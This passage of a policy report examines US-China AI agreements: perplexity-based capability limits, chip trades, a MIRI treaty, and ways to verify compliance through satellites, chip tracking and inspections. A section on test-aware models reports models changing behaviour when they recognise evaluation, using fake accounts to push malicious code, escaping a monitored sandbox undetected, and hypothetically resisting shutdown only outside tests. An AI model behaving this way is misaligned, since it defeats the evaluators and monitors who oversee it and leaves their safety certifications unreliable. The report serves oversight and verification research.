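- a joint declaration that both countries should publish research on keeping AI under control;
- a statement by the two presidents about the danger of losing that control.

None of these agreements would slow anything by itself. The American side would open the talks with a technical briefing on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and take questions from the Chinese side. It would then ask directly whether Beijing was willing to discuss limits.

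The commitment to publish research is the most interesting of the five because cheating by one side would hardly matter. A Chinese laboratory could keep its best method to itself without anyone outside knowing. But if American laboratories published theirs anyway, Chinese developers could use them to make their models easier to control, which would benefit everyone who downloaded those models. The weakness is that such research can also make a model more useful. For example, a method that gets an agent to follow instructions reliably improves safety but also helps sell the product. The Center for American Progress would therefore share only research on control and alignment (making models pursue the goals people intend), while guarding other American technology.

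On 8 September, Bessent dismissed a pause, saying "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress replies that Chinese cooperation would remove that reason, though it admits that the American position might not change. Beijing has hinted at its own conditions through its state broadcaster, which asked Washington in a post to separate real security threats from technological competition and to prove that any rules would bind American companies equally. The Center for American Progress thinks the second condition is mostly met, since Washington has already held back Anthropic and OpenAI models while exempting Chinese open-weight ones. But to Beijing, restrictions meant to keep models from foreigners may not count as binding American companies.

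James Lewis of CEPA, who has negotiated with China, doubts that arms control is the right approach. When asked about it at Brookings in October, he said, "The short answer is no", and cited the lack of data for such negotiations and the two countries' different views of the risks.

### Evolving limits and the perplexity yardstick

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each threshold. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People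 must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair as long as nobody has specified a numerical limit or who would judge compliance.

One candidate for the number is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI's chief scientist had argued for a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). At each step, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. Its loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

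*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes the central passage of the proposal. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach a log-perplexity, or loss, of about 0.68 to 0.7. Developers would agree not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they had reached a specified goal in understanding AI behaviour. One such goal is to develop a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

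The same post points out that a limit on loss per token could treat models that predict equally well unequally, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 1,300 on the same passage, but one divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,950. Their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.67. If the limit were a minimum loss of 0.7 per token, the second model would violate it and the first would be well clear of it. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this.

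Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, raises deeper objections on Anthropic's behalf. Perplexity measures a model's performance after the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so a limit based on perplexity would miss much of what makes a model capable. Such a limit would also be easy to game and would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning. For example, a developer might stop the first stage just short of the limit and make up the difference with reinforcement learning.

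Even so, evidence from open-weight models suggests that a cap could slow AI progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, finds that reasoning models built on equally good text predictors still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. At that rate, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a cap, with an uncertainty range of 16 to 34 months. A cap would probably slow progress by no more than this, since companies would move money into methods it didn't restrict. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to closed models.

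Kaplan doesn't reject the idea. Anthropic published its own loss curve in response and wants to work on shared measures. Pachocki had already allowed for "other measurements". Both companies have therefore shown competitors, including Chinese ones, information about their progress that labs usually keep secret.

Neither company has explained how Chinese developers would join. If only American companies stopped at a limit, Chinese companies could reach it within months and keep going. A perplexity limit would be easier to check in China than in the United States. When a developer publishes the weights from the first stage of training, anyone can run private text through the model and calculate the loss. For OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, outsiders would have to trust the companies' reported results unless the companies let someone in to check.

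### Chips for safety

In a more ambitious bargain, the United States would loosen its controls on advanced chips and China would promise stronger safety measures. China's delegation went to the 2024 talks in Geneva wanting the controls lifted, and Singer argues that Washington should reject such a trade now as it did then. Sheehan argues that AI safety is a complicated, changing problem that people won't solve if they work on it half-heartedly, as a concession to a foreign government, and that the Americans should therefore walk away if concessions are all that Chinese officials want.

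One half of the trade is also easier to check than the other. The Fudan researchers call chips the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test" of sincerity in the AI dialogue, and they are right that everyone can see whether chips arrive. By May, Washington had reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. But the United States could not take back delivered chips, and a Chinese company could quietly cut its safety testing soon after receiving them. China also has doubts, because American rules route the chips through the United States for testing and Chinese buyers fear tampering.

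The case against the trade is weaker if China promises something visible. Suppose Washington released chips every three months, on condition that no Chinese company had published a model above an agreed threshold. Washington would see a breach immediately and withhold the next shipment, without having to judge how sincerely a laboratory was doing its tests. MacCarthy and Schonander reject even this kind of exchange because they don't want any bargaining in the talks. Even if released in instalments, the chips would also help China train stronger models, so the deal would delay publication but speed up development.

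### A treaty that depends on inspection

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligent AI to be catastrophic if it comes too soon, has drafted an agreement that would need extensive verification. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the training compute of new models and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using today's AI. Because the parties don't trust each other, inspectors would track AI chips and check what their owners used them for.

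Such a treaty would require both countries to reveal much of what they now hide about their AI work, including how many chips each has, where the chips are, and what its researchers are working on. But it would address loss of control directly and cover unreleased models.

*AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market think tank R Street, argues against signing any agreement of this kind because, when breaches are hard to detect, a party that cheats gains an advantage over one that complies. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited ships, which other countries could weigh and count, but AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage". MIRI's answer is in effect that chips are the equivalent, because they are physical and a large training run needs thousands of them.

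That answer works better for training than for research, because a few people with little equipment can develop a better method. Better methods also weaken the limit on training. Moonshot reached roughly GPT-5's level with far less compute, so a cap that prevents a dangerous model this year may fail next year. MIRI concedes that such advances would make its agreement less effective. Inspectors would then have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips.

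R Street's argument is much weaker against a promise not to publish model weights. A laboratory that obeys a research ban looks much like one that breaks it, but outsiders can check whether a model's weights are on a download site.

### How the proposals compare

The table ranks the proposals by how much risk we judge each would reduce if both countries kept to it. A delay in releasing dangerous open weights ranks highest among those that outsiders could largely check for themselves.

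| Rank | Proposal | Main risk reduced | Verification needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Treaty to halt work towards superintelligence | Loss of control, and misuse of future models | Very high: chips, data centers and research |
| 2 | Evolving limits on capability | Loss of control | High: training records of closed models |
| 3 | Scientists' red lines for AI systems | Loss of control and misuse | High: tests of unreleased models |
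| 4 | Delayed release of dangerous open weights | Misuse by criminals and terrorists | Low for open weights, moderate for matched tests of closed models |
| 5 | Keeping closed models from non-state actors | Theft and resale of access | Moderate: evidence from investigations |
| 6 | Incident notification | Escalation after an accident | Low: victims can report some breaches |
| 7 | Wider promise of human control over strategic weapons | Accidental war | High, and neither military is likely to allow it |
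| 8 | Certification before hosting | Misuse and unsafe products | Low: hosting sites are public |
| 9 | Published safety research and talks on pacing | Loss of control | Low: each side gains by publishing |
| 10 | "AI safety in parallel" | Careless development | Almost none |
| 11 | Brookings exchange of findings | Careless development, on a shorter list of risks | Almost none |
| 12 | Chips for general safety promises | Unclear, and it could add to the risk | High for China's half of the trade |

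## What can each side check without entering the other's laboratories?

Each government can test any model the other country's companies publish, and can use satellites to find most of the other's large data centers. Neither can see from outside what those data centers are computing, so a limit on publishing weights is much easier to check than a limit on training. A ban on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would be especially hard to check from outside, because the largest sites could now finish such a run in about three days.

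The table lists the main ways to check, from the least intrusive to the most.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing published weights | What a released model can do | Unreleased models, and how a company trained the model | In use |
| Satellite images and electricity data | Large data centers and their rough capacity | What the chips compute, and small sites | In use for large sites |
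| Chip sales records | Who bought how many chips | Smuggled chips, and sales inside the other country | Partly in use |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Potentially anything, including secret projects | Whatever insiders keep quiet about | In use, with uncertain results |
| Declared records | Whether a company's account of its training holds up | Training runs the company leaves out | Needs research |
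| Remote checks on chips | Where a chip is, and perhaps what it is doing | Unregistered chips | About a year away for location, longer for the rest |
| On-site inspection | How many working chips a site has | What happens between visits | Ready, but slow and costly |

### Testing published models

Anyone can test published weights, so a breach of a release limit would be easy to prove. An anonymous upload would be harder to trace, but only a few companies could have trained the model.

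Outsiders could not test a forbidden model that a company had trained and kept private. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) points out that tests of public products miss secret uses of AI, such as hacking campaigns or unsafe research inside a company. A dishonest company running a model on its own servers could also recognise the testers, perhaps by their IP addresses, and feed them misleading answers. Testers could avoid this if they were able to download the weights and run the model themselves.

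A government that discovered a forbidden training run could stop the company from using or releasing the model, but it could not undo a release. The developer would therefore have to test the model before publishing it, and outsiders could check whether it had reported the results honestly by repeating the tests within days.

### Models that recognise a test

A promise based on tests is only useful if models behave the same way in tests as in real use. The UK AI Security Institute's main worry here is "evaluation awareness", in which a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to Phoenix News' *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese report on the institute's December findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

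A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity and found that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) cites these figures in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, and criticizes Anthropic for not reporting how much the behaviour changed or in which direction.

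Even testers with good access can disagree about what a result means. During one of the British institute's evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to accept malicious code. Newer Claude models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether they improved because of better training or because they knew they were being tested. Two rival governments would find it much harder to settle such a disagreement.

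Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed that companies could sell a model only if it resisted shutdown in fewer than 1% of test runs. A model that resisted 10% of the time in ordinary use, but almost never when its inputs looked like a test, would pass. Both governments would then have certified a model that resisted shutdown far more often than they meant to allow, even though nobody had cheated. If this came out later, each government might suspect the other's developers of training models to spot tests.

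A test that finds a dangerous ability is good evidence that the model has it, because a model can't fake a successful break-in. A failed test is weaker evidence that the ability is absent, because the model may have held back. Open weights help with this problem because outside testers can fine-tune the model and search its internal activity for signs that it recognised the test.

Some commitments would depend on monitoring models as they work, and this is getting harder too. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. Many monitors read the reasoning a model writes down as it works. But Phoenix News reports that GPT-6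 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, whereas earlier models had managed only six-minute problems.

The institute also let models try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can do. A monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model, whose safeguards the institute had switched off, refused to try in 64% of runs. Monitoring still works fairly well for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but the institute sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

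### Why the number of weights is a poor guide to compute

Testers who download a model can count its weights, but they can't work out from that count how much compute its developer used. China's draft export rules limit both, at two trillion weights and 10²⁶ operations, and a model can easily exceed one limit while staying far below the other.

As a rule of thumb, training a model takes 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP), where N is the number of weights the model uses for each word-piece and D is the number of word-pieces in the training text. Meta's Llama 3.1 is a "dense" model, so it uses all 405 billion of its weights for each word-piece. DeepSeek's V3 is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) puts training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 and 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3.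 DeepSeek thus trained V3 with less than a tenth of the compute, although V3 has about two-thirds more weights.

A mixture-of-experts model with two trillion weights that uses 50 billion at a time takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 20 trillion word-pieces, a small fraction of China's compute limit. A dense model with one trillion weights takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the same text, which is over the limit, though it has half as many weights. Outsiders can work out how many weights a published model uses at a time, but they usually have to take the developer's word for how much text it was trained on and how much computing went into later stages such as reinforcement learning.

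### A 10²⁶ FLOP run seen from outside

A training run of 10²⁶ operations (FLOP) would need about 29,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, running for 100 days. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, but chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so a developer might get 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. Over the 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, each chip would contribute about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including a share of the servers and network equipment, the 29,000 chips would draw roughly 40 megawatts.

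The power figure is probably about right for this kind of chip. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 150 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts each. Newer chips do more computation per watt.

A new 40-megawatt building would be fairly easy to spot, but a developer that already has a big data center wouldn't need to build one. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the Memphis data center has 946 megawatts of computing equipment, equivalent to 1.1 million H100s. The 100-day run would use about 4% of its power. The owner could finish the run in 2.6 days by using the whole site.

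The next table repeats the calculation for smaller and larger runs. It also includes Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* puts at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. The times are somewhat too short, because it is hard to keep a whole site working efficiently on one model.

| Training run | Chips needed for 100 days | Power | Time using all of Colossus 2 | Time using all of Horinger |
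|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 4 MW | 6 hours | 4 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 40 MW | 2.6 days | 36 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 405 MW | 26 days | About a year |

Satellite images can show that a country is able to do a 10²⁶ FLOP run, but not whether it has done one. The problem is growing quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, the largest site in early 2028 could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about 16 hours.

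Satellites would be more useful for checking a limit on capacity, such as a promise not to build any site above 500 megawatts, but the governments would have to allow for error. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) says that its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. An estimate of 600 megawatts would therefore be a reason to ask questions but not proof of a breach.

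### What satellites and power lines reveal

AI chips produce a lot of heat, so analysts look for cooling equipment in satellite images. A data center with 10,000 H100s needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look odd beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres. One with 1,000 uses the same kind of rooftop units as a hospital or supermarket. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts and may fail below that. The threshold is based on a single study, in which an image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

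Open-source researchers can already estimate the size of some Chinese sites this way. In November 2026, Epoch AI lowered its estimate for Horinger from 184 to 170 megawatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the site's computing capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2. Finding every site is much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that Epoch AI had located the sites of just 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, partly because it looked only for large facilities.

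Electricity records could narrow the search, because a data center draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike an office block. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and Washington would need Chinese utilities to hand over the records. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, notes that electricity data is less sensitive than most intelligence and so easier to share. The draft also says satellites should be able to see the power lines that feed a large site, or the construction work if the lines are buried.

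A government that deliberately hid a site would have a better chance of avoiding detection. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, a range that includes the 29,000 in the example. Underwater sites are unlikely, though a Chinese company already runs small commercial ones off Hainan. Teague and colleagues think only a rich state could train a frontier model in one, because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs. Underground or disguised buildings on land are more plausible. Spreading a training run over many small sites also makes satellite and power checks less effective, and Rahman recommends relying more on chip registries, whistleblowers and inspections to detect such runs.

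### Following chips from the factory

New AI chips are easier to track than installed ones. A few companies control key steps in chip production. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC of Taiwan does most of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor. MIRI argues that sales records offer some assurance even against secret state projects, because those projects probably bought their chips through ordinary channels at some point.

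The records still have big gaps. Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. That is enough for about 35 separate runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, each lasting 100 days.

Each government also knows more about its own companies' chip sales than about the other side's. Washington has no right to see Huawei's invoices for the Ascend chips it sells to Chinese customers, and Beijing has no right to see Nvidia's invoices. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates checks on export documents as having low effectiveness because sellers can forge the documents or hide behind shell companies.

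### Spies and insiders

People inside a project are the most direct source of information about what a data center is doing. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a run on 29,000 chips would have about 14 interruptions a day. The technicians who fix the faults would know that something large was running, though they might not know what it was.

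Governments could quickly start using whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence, because none of the three requires new technology. Baker and colleagues count them among their six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle provide separate evidence of compliance. Wasil and colleagues also included whistleblower protection in a 2024 survey of ways to verify AI agreements, along with financial intelligence, which means tracking payments for chips and power.

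It is hard to know how well any of this would work between the United States and China. An engineer at an American laboratory can talk to a journalist or a member of Congress, while a Chinese engineer who reported a secret state project to foreigners would risk a long prison sentence. Washington would therefore probably have to rely more on spies, and Beijing could learn more from the American press. Intelligence is also poor public evidence, because a government that accused the other of cheating might have to reveal its source or ask everyone to trust it.

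### Checking a company's own records

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check a company's claims about its training runs. Software built into the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory. The company would keep enough information about each run to prove how it had reached those weights. An inspector could later collect the snapshots and compare them with the company's records. For example, the inspector might restart the training from one snapshot, using the declared data and code, and see whether it led to the next.

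This could show that a declared run was real, in principle without exposing the company's model or data to a rival. Finding runs that the company doesn't declare is harder. One approach is to add up all the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done. Baker and colleagues suggest attaching sensors, such as power meters, so that inspectors don't have to trust the company's own measurements.

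The accounts for Colossus 2 would have to be very exact to reveal a secret run of 10²⁶ operations. At 40% use, the site can do about 3.8 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, so such a run would be only 2.6% of the total. Running the chips at 41% instead of the declared 40% would supply nearly enough operations for it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small jobs could hide within the sensors' margin of error. A limit of 10²⁷ would be much easier to enforce at such a site, since a secret run of that size would take up about a quarter of the 100-day total.

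### Remote checks on chips

Timing a chip's reply to a trusted server can help to prove where the chip is. The server sends a coded challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a key that identifies the chip. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is within about 1,500 kilometers of the server. If a chip sold to a Malaysian data center were moved to Beijing, it could not reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur that fast. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective and not invasive, and think the United States could introduce it for exports in about a year. It doesn't work well while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and it doesn't show what chips compute.

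A seller could also demand that a customer return a few randomly chosen chips at short notice. If the customer had secretly passed one chip in ten to someone else, a demand for 22 chips would include at least one missing chip about 90% of the time, however many the customer had bought. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as highly effective too, although nobody yet uses it to check exports.

More ambitious designs would have the chip keep a log of its own work. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually give the clearest picture, but rivals have more reason to distrust this method than any other. China would have to believe that an American chip contained no back door, and the United States would have to believe a log from a Chinese chip. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that people could use verification tools to do harm.

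Devices attached to the cables between chips might be more acceptable, because engineers from both countries could examine them first. But someone has to enter the data center to install them. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around both kinds of device until researchers make much more progress.

### Inspecting data centers

Inspectors can count the chips in a data center, and check whether they are running, without examining any model. Such an inspection reveals much less than a laboratory visit, although either government might still refuse it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers these inspections possible now but too labor-intensive for continuous monitoring. Monthly inspections could easily miss a three-day training run.

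Inspectors can also be fooled. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme involved showing inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers after the real ones were gone. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors can guard against such deception by turning on the machines and checking the identity of everyone they meet.

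Video tours are cheaper than sending inspectors, but a company can stage them or generate false footage with AI. The American export control agency lacks the money and technology to enforce its existing rules well, so it would struggle to inspect many Chinese sites. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that it use remote checks routinely and send inspectors only when something looks wrong or the stakes are high.

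### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

Under a system called nuclear safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material into weapons. It keeps accounts of the material that countries declare and verifies them through inspections, cameras, satellite images and environmental samples. Researchers often propose something similar for AI, and Baker and colleagues adapted their framework from the agency's.

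The nuclear comparison works best for chips. Like enriched uranium, they are physical, expensive and hard to make in secret, so an agency could keep accounts of them. Negotiators could also copy the IAEA's practice of reporting apparent breaches and leaving punishment to governments. And they could treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a presumed breach, so that no one would have to prove what the site contained.

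Nuclear-style inspection works less well for AI models than for the chips that train them. Uranium enrichment leaves traces that inspectors can find long afterwards, but a chip shows no physical trace of the model it trained. Every bomb needs its own supply of nuclear material, whereas anyone with a finished model can copy it onto a portable drive. An agency could account for every chip in China and still not know how many copies of a model existed.

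The compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, whereas the amount of uranium in a bomb changes little from year to year. Rahman cites an estimate that training methods become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, which 3,200 chips drawing 4.5 megawatts could supply in 100 days. Satellites could not reliably find a site that small. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before any other part of a verification system.

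The politics also differ. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only countries without nuclear weapons to accept full safeguards. The United States and China accept IAEA inspections only at sites they volunteer, so neither has ever been subject to the system that people propose to copy.

A closer precedent is the 1987 treaty in which Washington and Moscow gave up their intermediate-range missiles. American inspectors monitored the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Each side could check what left the other's plant without seeing the production inside. Inspectors at the gates of a data center could count the chips going in, but they would not see a model leave, because its owner could send it out over the internet.
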